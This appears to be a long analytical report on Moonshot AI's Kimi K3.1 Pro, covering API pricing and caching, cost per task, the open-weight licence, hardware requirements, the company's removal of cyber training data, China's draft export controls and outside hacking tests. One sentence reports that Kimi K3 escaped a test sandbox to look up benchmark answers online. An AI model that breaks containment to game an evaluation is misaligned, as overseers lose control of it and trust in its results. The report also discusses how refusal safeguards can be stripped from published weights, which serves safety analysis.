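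K3.1 Pro costs a third less than K3. Kimi's pricing guide still listed K3 at its old price on 27 October, which left API customers little reason to choose the older model.

Two American models compete with K3.1 Pro at about the same price. Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also costs $2 for input and $10 for output. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index at the time, three points below K3.1 Pro, according to 송. Franzen puts Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the same price range, and that model ranked above K3.1 Pro at launch. For customers who only want API access, K3.1 Pro is therefore good value but not exceptional.

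DeepSeek is far cheaper. 虎嗅网 gives the off-peak price of V4.1-Flash-1017 as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, with both prices doubling at peak times. A million tokens of each costs $0.75 off-peak, a sixteenth of Kimi's $12. The example job would cost at most about 4 cents on DeepSeek, even without a discount for cached input.

虎嗅网 points out that the cheaper model saves money only on jobs it can do. If a program can check the result, a company could try DeepSeek first and pay for Kimi only when DeepSeek fails. Assuming equal token counts and off-peak prices, this saves money as long as DeepSeek succeeds more than about one time in eight. DeepSeek scored 42.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a difficult benchmark. Going straight to K3.1 Pro makes more sense when a person has to check the work, because the checker's time makes each failed attempt cost much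 more than the tokens.

According to Kimi's *Model Pricing*, batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer, cost 60 per cent of the standard price on K3.1 Pro and K3. Kimi's *API pricing* lists an extra $0.004 for each web search, so a research task with 250 searches costs a dollar more.

### How caching lowers an agent's bill

A model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent has to resend the conversation at every step. According to Cloudflare, which runs models for other companies, a coding agent typically resends all its earlier prompts, tool definitions and history, often with only a few new lines added.

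If an agent begins with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, adds 2,000 at each step, and resends all earlier tokens with every request, its hundredth request contains 218,000 tokens and all hundred together contain 11.9 million. At K3.1 Pro's full input price, they would cost $23.80. Caching reduces this to $2.77, because each of the 218,000 distinct tokens costs the full price once and a tenth of it each time it is repeated.

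In this example, input costs $3.43 with Opus 5.5, only 24 per cent more than with K3.1 Pro, because cached tokens cost $0.20 per million on both models. The saving from using K3.1 Pro for long agent jobs is therefore smaller than the difference in list prices, although its output still costs half as much.

Caching works only when the beginning of a request exactly matches the beginning of an earlier one. If one word changes, the server has to process everything after it again. Kimi's caching guide therefore advises developers to put fixed instructions and reference material first, and to keep timestamps and random identifiers out of them. A developer who put the current time at the top of the agent's instructions would pay the full $23.80.

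Moonshot lists writing to the cache as a separate charge. According to the software directory TrustList, the standard version costs $2 per million tokens to keep text for five minutes and $4 to keep it for an hour. The five-minute option is the default and adds nothing to the bill, because it replaces an equal charge for ordinary input. Each reuse restarts the five minutes for free, so an agent that sends a request every minute never needs the one-hour option. Anthropic charges $5 to write to Opus's cache, a quarter more than for ordinary input, and the $3.43 above includes this.

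The one-hour option is for people who pause between requests. A programmer with a conversation of 400,000 tokens pays $0.80 to store it for five minutes, and another $0.80 after each longer break. Storing it for an hour costs $1.60, and each return within the hour costs $0.08. With one such break, the one-hour option is slightly more expensive in total ($1.68 against $1.60), but with two it is less expensive ($1.76 against $2.40). These figures leave out the new text in each request. In the example job, storing the 50,000 new tokens for an hour would raise the total from $0.33 to $0.43.

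### Cost per task

SemiAnalysis argues that customers should compare models by cost per task instead of cost per token. A model that charges half as much per token but uses twice as many tokens costs the same per task.

K3.1 Pro used 150 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index, well above the median of 87 million for comparable models, and Artificial Analysis calculated an average cost of $2.11 per task. But Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting used 260 million output tokens and cost $5.98 per task, 2.8 times K3.1 Pro's cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

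The output alone would have cost about $1,500 for K3.1 Pro and $5,200 for Opus, a ratio of almost 3.5. The ratio for the whole task is probably lower because cached input costs the same on both. The comparison also uses the most expensive of Opus's five settings. A fairer test of value would use the cheapest setting that still matches K3.1 Pro's score.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* lists K3 at $2.00 per task on the same version of the index. K3.1 Pro therefore costs about 5 per cent more per task, although Moonshot cut the token price by a third and the new model wrote slightly fewer tokens. The token price alone is thus a poor guide to the cost of a task. The most likely explanation for the increase is that K3.1 Pro takes more steps on agent tasks and so resends more input. It may also use more of its tokens on the tests that count most in the average.

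The extra money seems well spent. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3 succeeded in about one in eight attempts and K3.1 Pro in two out of three. If an attempt costs the same on both models, a finished task costs less than a fifth as much on K3.1 Pro.

The $2.11 figure is a poor forecast of what an ordinary request will cost. Artificial Analysis averages the cost per task within each test, then combines these averages using the tests' weights in the index, so a test with very long tasks can dominate the result. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $10.57 per task on AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects, and took nearly an hour on each. That test has a 15 per cent weight, so it would account for $1.59 of K3's $2.00 if the cost was similar on the later version of the test. A company with shorter jobs should expect to pay much less.

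Costs from different versions of the index are not comparable either. In July, Artificial Analysis reported a cost of $0.94 per task for K3. By October the figure had more than doubled, though the model's price had not changed, because the tests had become longer and harder.

### Speed and the Highspeed version

Artificial Analysis measured K3.1 Pro at 77 output tokens per second, slightly below the average of 81. 송 reports 73 and TrustList 80.7, but such differences are normal because speed depends on how busy the servers are. K3 generated only 38 tokens per second, about half as many as K3.1 Pro. Users who find K3.1 Pro slow probably notice mostly how long its reasoning and answers are.

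At 77 tokens per second, the example job's 20,000 output tokens take about 4 minutes 20 seconds. If Highspeed is two to three times as fast, as Moonshot says, they would take between 1 minute 27 seconds and 2 minutes 10 seconds. The customer pays 30 cents more to save two to three minutes, or $6 to $8 per hour saved. That is worth paying when a programmer is waiting for the answer, but not when the job runs overnight.

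Franzen warns that faster writing doesn't speed up the rest of an agent's work, such as running tests or waiting for a website. If a one-hour job is half writing and half waiting, Highspeed would shorten it to 40 to 45 minutes.

Opus 5.5 has the same token prices as Highspeed and scores higher on the Intelligence Index. A customer therefore needs a specific reason to choose Highspeed, such as speed or a task on which Kimi does better.

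Speed matters most for very long outputs. According to 송, K3.1 Pro can write up to 943,718 tokens in a single reply, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra is limited to 128,000. A reply of the maximum length would cost $9.44 and take the standard version about 3 hours 24 minutes. Few people will want a reply that long, but a program could use one to convert a large body of code in a single request, where GPT-6.1 Terra would need eight.

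### Kimi's own products and the end of K2

Moonshot AI offers both versions on Kimi.ai, in Kimi Work, in its programming tool Kimi Code, and through the API. The Kimi home page offers tools for making slides, writing research reports, building websites and running tasks on a schedule. Moonshot added a tool called 3D Make together with K3.1 Pro. 虎嗅网 reports that users can view and edit a 3D model in the browser and export it for 3D printing.

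API customers pay for each token, but Kimi also sells memberships with usage limits. 虎嗅网 describes a Reddit user who asked for a basic 3D game and used up a five-hour allowance in about ten minutes without getting a result. At its usual speed, the standard version writes about 46,000 tokens in ten minutes, which would cost 46 cents through the API, not counting input. The user may have had Highspeed or a cheap plan, so this one complaint isn't enough to judge the size of the allowance. Still, people who want long 3D or coding jobs may want to compare a membership with the API before they subscribe.

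Customers can reduce the cost by choosing the low or medium reasoning setting instead of max. The $2.11 cost per task and the model's top score both apply only to the max setting. SemiAnalysis lists K3's settings as low, high and max, with max as the default, so developers who move from K3 may have to change the name of the middle setting in their software from "high" to "medium".

In companies with an enterprise workspace, employees can't use K3.1 Pro until an administrator switches it on, according to TrustList.

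Moonshot is withdrawing its older, cheaper models. It closed the K2 series to new API customers on 31 October and plans to retire the whole series by the end of December 2026. K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, and K3.1 Pro costs two and a half times as much. The new model is much more capable, and its context window is 1,048,576 tokens, up from 262,144.

That is a poor trade for a company that uses K2 for simple, high-volume work such as sorting customer messages. It could run K2's public weights on its own hardware, at a cost that depends on how fully it uses the machines, or switch to a cheap competitor such as DeepSeek. The Flash model that Moonshot is developing might keep some of these customers, but only if it arrives before they leave.

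## The published weights: licence, size and hardware

Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face on 4 November 2026 under its own licence. Companies can now run the model on their own machines instead of paying Moonshot's token prices, but this requires more than 1.5 terabytes of fast chip memory.

Moonshot publishes the weights on Hugging Face in the safetensors format, which holds only numbers and their labels, so opening a file cannot run hidden code. The repository also contains Python code that defines the model. Anyone who loads K3.1 Pro through Transformers, a widely used software library, has to allow that code to run, and a cautious company will read it first. The model card describes the architecture, including the changed attention layers, but Moonshot's technical report on K3 is still the fullest account of most of the design.

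### The licence

Hugging Face lists the licence as "kimi-k3.1-pro", a separate document from the one Moonshot wrote for K3 in July. The K3 licence is the best guide to the likely terms, but Moonshot tightened its terms between K2 and K3 and may have changed them again. A company near any of the limits below should check the new text.

In the K3 licence, Moonshot AI gives anyone free permission to use, copy, alter, distribute and sell the weights and the accompanying code. Five clauses then set the conditions:

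1. Anyone who passes on the software must include the copyright notice, and users must obey the law.
2. A company with a "Model as a Service" business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months.
3. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".
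4. Clauses 2 and 3 do not cover internal use, or use through Moonshot's own products or a partner it has certified.
5. Moonshot gives no warranty and accepts no liability for the model or its output.

"Model as a Service" means letting outsiders run or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. An API is the usual example. The term doesn't cover a product with Kimi built into one specific feature, or a service that only passes requests on to another host.

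The $20 million threshold in clause 2 applies to a company's total revenue, so a cloud company can exceed it without earning anything from Kimi. Interconnected, a technology newsletter unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. A large cloud company that sells access to other models would apparently also need an agreement to use Kimi in its own paid chatbot, even if it didn't sell access to Kimi.

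A bank with billions in revenue, by contrast, could run K3 for its own staff without asking Moonshot or displaying the name. But the definition of internal use excludes any use that makes the model's outputs available to third parties. A consulting firm that sends clients reports written with K3 does not qualify, but it would have no extra duties unless it met the conditions in clause 2 or 3.

The standard MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Moonshot released K2 under a modified version that added only a requirement to display the model's name, and ScanCode LicenseDB still lists that version as permissive, under the entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. Willison (2026) notes that the K3 licence no longer uses the name "modified MIT".

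The K3 licence does not meet the usual definition of open source, maintained by the Open Source Initiative. That definition rules out discrimination against any group or field of business, and clause 2 of the licence singles out companies that sell access to models. Even a plain MIT licence would not make K3.1 Pro fully open source under the Initiative's separate definition for AI, which also requires detailed information about the training data. Moonshot AI has not published that information. "Open-weight" is therefore the accurate term. Moonshot uses it in the K3.1 Pro announcement, and Willison credits the company with using it consistently for K3.

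### How much memory the model needs

The 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each and 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. 问舟 gives the same two figures and concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has almost no chance of running the model.

The actual files are slightly larger. Interconnected puts the K3 package at 1.56 terabytes, and a copy on Hugging Face is split into 96 weight files of up to about 17 gigabytes each. Much of the difference comes from the scale factors in the MXFP4 format. Every 32 weights share one 8-bit factor, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight, so the 2.72 trillion weights in the routed experts need 1.45 terabytes. The Korean forum PyTorchKR gives the model's exact total as 2.78 trillion weights, which leaves about 57 billion outside those experts. If Moonshot stores these at 16 bits, they add 0.11 terabytes and bring the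 package to 1.56 terabytes.

K3.1 Pro has almost the same number of parameters as K3, so its files should be about the same size. Hugging Face labels both models "8-bit precision", probably because the files pack two 4-bit numbers into each 8-bit byte. Downloading 1.56 terabytes at one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours.

The model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do its arithmetic. The table gives the smallest number of chips whose combined memory can hold the weights.

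| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for the 4-bit files (1.56 TB) | Chips at 16 bits (5.6 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 6 | 20 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 40 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 70 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (consumer card) | 32 GB | 49 | 175 |

These minimums leave little or no room for users' conversations. The K3 instructions for vLLM, a free program for running language models on servers, call for at least eight of the largest chips, and for several servers under production traffic. The vLLM developers have also verified that K3 runs on two servers with H200 chips, usually 16 chips in total.

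Eight 288-gigabyte chips have 2,304 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 744 after the weights are loaded. A K3 conversation that fills the context window needs about 29 gigabytes, so at most 25 would fit, and fewer in practice because the software also needs working memory. Fitting that many requires dividing the stored tokens among the chips. If each chip keeps a full copy of every conversation, only three fit.

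This choice also affects speed. 中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026) reports a test in which a single server with eight B300s ran K3 and received ten requests at once. With 64,000 tokens of input per request, vLLM finished in 100.5 seconds and the rival program SGLang in 150.8. With 200,000 tokens per request, SGLang took 225.3 seconds and vLLM 295.2. The testers attribute the reversal mainly to having SGLang, but not vLLM, divide the stored tokens among the eight chips. They warn that other settings differed too, so the test is a poor basis for choosing between the programs. It does show that one server can handle ten long requests at once, though each user may wait several minutes.

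K3.1 Pro should need less memory per conversation when run with vLLM, which supported the model from the first day and can store its compressed attention vectors in 8 or 4 bits. K3's figure of 29 gigabytes assumes 16 bits, so the smaller formats would reduce it to roughly a half or a quarter, plus a smaller amount for the new indexer.

### Why few active parameters do not save memory

K3.1 Pro uses only 104 billion of its weights per token, but it needs all of them in memory because the router selects different experts for each token and in each layer, and may select any of them.

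A busy server also processes many tokens at once. If the router chose experts at random with equal probability, 10 tokens would use about 16 per cent of a layer's experts, 64 tokens 68 per cent, and 256 tokens 99 per cent. The server therefore needs almost all the weights at almost every step. This favours large hosts, because they can read an expert's weights once and use them for every token routed to that expert.

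A hobbyist could keep the experts on a fast solid-state drive and load them as needed, but the model would be extremely slow. Each token needs about 26 gigabytes of expert weights, which a drive reading 14 gigabytes per second would take almost two seconds to load if none were already in memory. At that rate, an answer of 20,000 tokens would take more than ten hours, compared with a little over four minutes on Moonshot's standard service.

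Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for efficient serving, according to 凤凰网's *SemiAnalysis：Kimi K3将需要更多的GPU、HBM、DRAM和网络* (2026). Splitting each layer's 896 experts across 64 chips puts 14 on each chip, compared with 112 on an eight-chip server. Each chip therefore has fewer weights to read and more memory free for conversations. But the chips have to exchange far more data, so they need very fast links. SemiAnalysis puts the bandwidth within Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 and GB300 racks at 18 times that of a conventional DGX B200 system.

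TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Ascend 950 and Atlas A3 systems, which gives Chinese companies a way to run the model without chips from Nvidia or other American suppliers. An industry commentator quoted by 凤凰网 says Huawei's Ascend 950 SuperPod also comes in a 64-chip configuration.

Newer hardware should also lower the cost. vLLM (2026) already runs Moonshot's models on Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72. In an early test on agent work, each chip processed 7.8 times as much as one in a GB200 rack at the same response speed, although the gain for K3.1 Pro may differ.

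### Who hosts the model, and who can run it

K3's prices are the best indication of what outside hosts will charge for K3.1 Pro. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven companies offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts. Most charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Moonshot. SiliconFlow, another host, also charges those prices and matches Moonshot's $0.30 for cached input.

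Open-weight models rarely have so many hosts charging the developer's price. The licence may be one reason, since large hosts need Moonshot's agreement and Moonshot has little interest in helping them undercut it. The hardware may also be too expensive to leave much room for discounts. Either reason would apply to K3.1 Pro, so other hosts' prices are likely to stay close to Moonshot's $2 and $10. Another host may still appeal to customers who want their data kept in a particular country or covered by an existing cloud contract.

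Companies that host Kimi models can add their own restrictions. Databricks, an American data company, forbids customers from using the models or their outputs to build competing AI systems. The K3 licence has no such ban, so a customer who wants to train a rival model would have to download the weights or find a host with different terms. Another host, SiliconFlow, does not offer fine-tuning for K3.

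Running K3.1 Pro privately makes financial sense only with heavy use. At an illustrative rent of $5 an hour per accelerator, a server with eight accelerators costs $960 a day. The example job in the previous section costs $0.33 through Moonshot's API, so the server would have to complete about 2,900 such jobs a day to break even. That requires an average of 670 output tokens per second around the clock, equal to serving nearly nine users at once at the API's usual speed. The estimate excludes pay for the engineers who keep the server running.

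Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, likewise wrote of K3 in July that a model of this size needs serious hardware to run at scale. The realistic operators are cloud companies, governments and large firms. At the assumed price, a university group could still rent such a server for a day for less than many laboratory experiments cost.

### What publication permits

For a hospital or a bank, the main benefit of private hosting is that confidential records never leave its own systems. Private hosting also lets it keep using the same version for as long as it likes. A company that runs K2's weights itself, for example, is unaffected by K2's retirement from Moonshot's API. The K3 licence has no end date and no clause that lets Moonshot withdraw permission at will.

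Publishing the weights also lets others train the model further, though the memory needed depends heavily on the method. A common rule of thumb for adjusting every weight is 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which holds the weights, the planned changes to them and the training program's records. K3.1 Pro would therefore need about 45 terabytes, or 156 of the 288-gigabyte chips. LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights, needs much less. LMSYS (2026) used it on K3's 4-bit weights for its 12-hour reinforcement learning run, with the same chips both generating attempts and training. Companies can also convert the weights and redistribute them. NVIDIA, for example, has published K3 in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, and lists the K3 licence alongside its own terms.

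With the weights, researchers can record the model's internal values as it runs to study how it reaches an answer, which an API does not allow. They can also rerun public benchmarks on a fixed set of weights, whereas a company may change the model behind its API without notice. A host's service can also differ from the original, for example if the host rounds the weights more coarsely to save memory. Moonshot offers a tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, to check hosts for such problems, and outsiders can use the weights to compare a host's service with the original themselves.

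The weights don't reveal how much computing power Moonshot spent on training, and outsiders still cannot repeat its private finance and hallucination tests.

Moonshot cannot undo the release. If someone finds a serious fault, the company can correct the model on its own service and publish new weights, but it cannot make anyone replace an old copy. It could sue a large company that broke the licence, but it is unlikely to find an anonymous user who runs the model on rented chips. It also cannot monitor requests on other people's machines or block harmful ones, so any safeguard it wanted to last had to be in the weights before 4 November.

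## Moonshot's attempt to limit the model's hacking ability

Before publishing the weights, Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing cyber-related material from the model's training while keeping the general coding tasks. On the company's own test, this lowered the share of real software flaws that the model could exploit from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent, probably a difference of two tasks.

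### What Moonshot removed, and why

As post-training grew, Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. Maier reports that the company traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. According to Antipov's article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (2026), Moonshot cleaned both sources but kept ordinary tasks in writing and debugging programs.

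Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That is plausible for the text it was trained on, since any large collection of programming material includes some about security. It is less plausible for the reinforcement learning, because somebody has to choose each kind of task and decide how to score it. Perhaps the aim was to train the model to find and fix flaws.

The removal probably missed some material. Moonshot did no new pretraining for K3.1 Pro, so the model likely retains whatever K3 learned about security from its original training text. Security material also overlaps with ordinary programming material. A report of a memory error and its fix is useful to both programmers and attackers, and a filter strict enough to catch every such report would remove a lot of good debugging material.

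AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Moonshot's explanation that it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot apparently counts closed models as part of that frontier, because it adds that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The rule sets no fixed limit, so Moonshot could publish a much more dangerous model next year without breaking it if a closed model had reached the same level first.

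Hacking ability can also cause problems even when no user asks for an attack. Constantin recalls that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### The comparison as an experiment

Moonshot trained two versions of K3.1 Pro by the same recipe, one with the security material and one without, and gave both an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. Its tasks reproduce recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It must then write a working exploit in an isolated environment, with the software's protections switched on, and retrieve a hidden string as proof. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts works.

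The last two columns of the table assume that the test has 21 tasks, each marked as a pass or a fail.

| Model | Score (per cent) | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5 | 19 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 | 3 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 17 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 | 14 |

The figure of 21 tasks is an inference from the four scores, each of which is a rounded multiple of 1/21. Among tests with fewer than 100 tasks, only those with 21, 42, 63 or 84 tasks could produce all four scores. If the test had more than 21 tasks, at least one score would probably have fallen between multiples of 1/21.

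The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19.0 per cent, but the released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the version with the security material had gained over K3, or 83 per cent. The 83 per cent figure is more useful for judging the risk, because it shows that most of the ability K3.1 Pro had gained since July was still there when Moonshot published it.

Twenty-one tasks are too few to be sure that the removal had any effect. If the two versions were equally good and the six failures fell between them at random, the version with the security material would have two or fewer about a third of the time. The experiment is well designed, since it changes one thing and holds the rest of the recipe constant, but it needs more tasks, or many more attempts at the same ones, before the 9.5-point difference can measure how much the removal achieved.

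The scoring may also hide part of the effect, because allowing three attempts brings strong models' scores closer together. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the two versions would succeed on a single attempt about 54 and 42 per cent of the time, and K3 about 13 per cent. The released model would then have kept 72 per cent of the gain instead of 83. These figures are only an illustration, because real tasks differ in difficulty. Moonshot must have the actual success rates on single attempts, which would show whether the scoring hides part of the effect.

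The test has no strict limit on time or on how much the model writes. If the removal made each exploit take twice as long, the attacker would pay more, but the score might not change.

Antipov warns against reading the 81 per cent as a success rate against arbitrary software. The tasks are specially prepared, and the model starts with a hint and the vulnerable code. A real attacker often has neither, and usually has to find the flaw first. But much important software has public source code, and attackers can study a newly disclosed flaw before every user has installed the fix.

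Without removing the data, K3.1 Pro would have done slightly better on this test than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but it did slightly worse. By Moonshot's own figures, an attacker who wanted the missing ability could have used DeepSeek's cheaper model instead. That makes the release less dangerous, since it added little to what was already available, but it also reduces the benefit of removing the data. However, a one-task difference is too small to rank the two models, and K3.1 Pro did far better than DeepSeek's model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it may be more capable in attacks that require many steps.

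### Why coding skill carries over to hacking

Writing an exploit takes much the same skills as difficult debugging. To find the cause of a crash, a programmer reads unfamiliar code, works out what the program holds in memory at each point, and forms and tests theories, often dozens of times. Someone writing an exploit does the same, but then tries to control the failure instead of preventing it. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro heavily on long tasks of this kind because paying customers want a model that can do them.

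The comparison with K3 supports this explanation. If the test has 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro solved ten more than K3 even without the security material, and the material added only two. Antipov reports that Moonshot also concludes that a model gets better at hacking as it gets better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out longer sequences of actions, even when nobody trains it to hack. Z.ai similarly said that GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities advanced faster than it expected during post-training, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

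The carry-over may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. Some security material may have slipped through the filter and produced part of the gain. K3 also had trouble running commands, both on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and in Agent Arena, and an agent that keeps mistyping its commands will fail to build an exploit however well it understands the flaw. Fixing this problem would have helped on any task in a terminal, so it could account for some of the rise from 33.3 to 81.0 per cent.

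If most of the ability comes from general coding, filtering can remove only the smaller part that depends on security knowledge. To get well below 81 per cent, Moonshot would probably have had to make the model worse at coding, its main selling point. The company says that it preserved performance in ordinary programming. Scores for both versions on Terminal-Bench or Kimi Code Bench would show whether the filtering reduced that performance, and how much more Moonshot could have removed.

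### Data removal, refusals and monitoring

Developers of closed models rely more on training the model to refuse harmful requests and on monitoring how customers use it. Both safeguards work much less well once the weights are public.

Refusal training teaches a model not to use an ability but leaves the ability in place. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that people who have the weights can remove such safeguards. Refusals can also be weak from the start. According to NIST, the American standards agency, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and simulated attacks in government tests.

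Monitoring still lets Moonshot and other hosts block a suspicious customer, but an attacker can avoid it by running the weights on rented chips.

Removing security material from the training data keeps that knowledge out of the weights, so users can't unlock it. They have to supply the information with each request or train the model further, and the protection depends on how much effort that takes. Restoring the knowledge might take far more effort than undoing refusals, or about the same if the model needs only a small amount of security material to catch up.

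Antipov wrote in October that nobody knew how hard it would be to restore the model's hacking ability, and that Moonshot had offered no independent evidence that its method was robust. The lack of such evidence is the most serious gap in the company's case. The released model scored at most a few tasks below the other version, which gives some reason for pessimism. LMSYS's 12-hour training run on K3 also shows that a short run can sometimes achieve a lot when a model already has most of the skills.

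Moonshot could answer the question better than anyone, because it has both versions. It could train the released model on security material in stages and report how much data and computing power it took to reach 90.5 per cent. If that took nearly as much as the original training, the removal would be a barrier to most attackers. If it took a few hours on rented chips, the removal would mainly stop people who weren't trying very hard. Outside laboratories can now run the same experiment on the public weights, but would have to use a different test.

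### The dispute over whether the step was enough

Moonshot has not published xdev-bench-hard, which weakens both the score and the company's central claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind older closed models. Maier objects that this comparison rests on an internal benchmark that nobody outside the company can check. He also considers 81 per cent high for a model that anyone can download. The secrecy is understandable, since a public set of working attack tasks would help attackers and developers who wanted to train for the benchmark. Moonshot could keep the tasks secret and still have its results checked by letting a government institute or another laboratory run the test privately.

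AISI's tests give the claim some support, since the closed model that K3.1 Pro matched on AISI's new cyber ranges dates from June 2026. But matching an older closed model does not make an open-weight release equally safe. An attacker whom Anthropic would block from using its model gets no benefit from that model's ability. K3.1 Pro gives that attacker everything it can do beyond earlier open-weight models, even if it does not advance the frontier. Moonshot's rule does not account for this difference. The rule makes more sense if defenders have enough time between the two releases to use the closed models to find and fix flaws.

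Moonshot argues that open weights benefit defenders. AsiaOne reports that more organisations can inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. Owners of private software start with an advantage because most attackers don't have the source code. According to Maier, Moonshot also says that capability should spread gradually.

The strength of this argument depends on what happens after someone finds a flaw. An attacker can use it at once, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and install it everywhere. Old and neglected systems often have nobody left to do that work. The organisations responsible for them may also be unable to afford the hardware for K3.1 Pro. They would then use a hosted service, and a closed model might work just as well for them.

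The argument is also hard to reconcile with what Moonshot removed. According to Antipov, this included material on finding vulnerabilities, which defenders need, as well as material on offensive operations. Only a separate test of finding and repairing flaws could show whether defenders lost more than attackers did. Ideally a filter would reduce only the ability to write exploits, but this overlaps so much with the ability to find and repair flaws that it may not be possible.

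Maier nevertheless values the comparison and suggests that other developers, open and closed, could be asked for the same one. That seems right, because most statements about safety training give only the result for the finished model, so readers can't tell what the training changed. Moonshot reported that its method had only a modest effect, and nearly two weeks before publishing the weights, it told readers that the model was still good at exploiting software.

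### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, a week before the launch, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed new limits on technology exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. It would also restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which companies would need a licence to export. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

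The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that such technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and warned that non-state groups could obtain it. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), issued in September by TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, had already warned that AI was making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale.

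The draft would do little to stop a release like K3.1 Pro. Developers who open-source restricted AI technology would automatically get licences, which the spokesperson said would be approved more or less on filing. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Moonshot published its weights before the comment period ended, so the final rules would not cover them. Selling access through an API or an app would not count as exporting the model.

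The boundary between the draft's two cyber categories could matter more. The draft would restrict discovering vulnerabilities and ban generating malicious code, and a general model that writes exploits does something between the two. An automatic licence would not help if the model were classed as banned technology. The ministry says most entries have specific technical criteria, but officials could still have to decide which category a strong coding model belongs in.

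When Moonshot published the weights, companies already had to register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there. This requirement took effect on 16 October, and companies judge for themselves whether their technology is listed. Moonshot's licence lets people in other countries use the weights, so the company had to consider whether K3.1 Pro counted as technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

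Moonshot probably did not remove the data in response to the draft, because it had to filter the data before training the released model, and training at this scale takes longer than a week. The company may have known the draft was coming, though, since the ministries say they consulted major companies beforehand. It could equally have acted because of the attention to K3's behaviour in August, or for the reason it gave.

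The draft is consistent with a policy that was still unsettled. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness with "security and controllability", both of which Xi Jinping had called for in the same speech. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing could shut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

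If Beijing wanted to stop a dangerous model, it would have to act before publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right points. Beijing's draft creates such a point by requiring a licence, but grants it automatically to open-source releases. Beijing could tighten that exception later, and a developer that had measured a reduction in its model's hacking ability would then have a stronger case for permission to publish.

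## Outside tests of the model's hacking ability

In late 2026, Britain's AISI tested K3.1 Pro's hacking ability on three simulated company networks and found it about equal to that of Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model of June 2026. In July, a joint British and American assessment had found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models.

### The July assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July, four days before Moonshot published K3's weights, CAISI (2026), NIST's AI testing centre, released a preliminary assessment it had carried out with AISI. The two institutes used one benchmark and one simulated network.

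The benchmark was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It tests models on 41 recent security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model starts with a known flaw and is scored on how far it gets towards full control of the target.

The simulated network was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which contains about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model worked alone and had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. The table combines CAISI's results with the exact ExploitBench scores from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

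| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score (per cent) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 76.2 |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control, of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |
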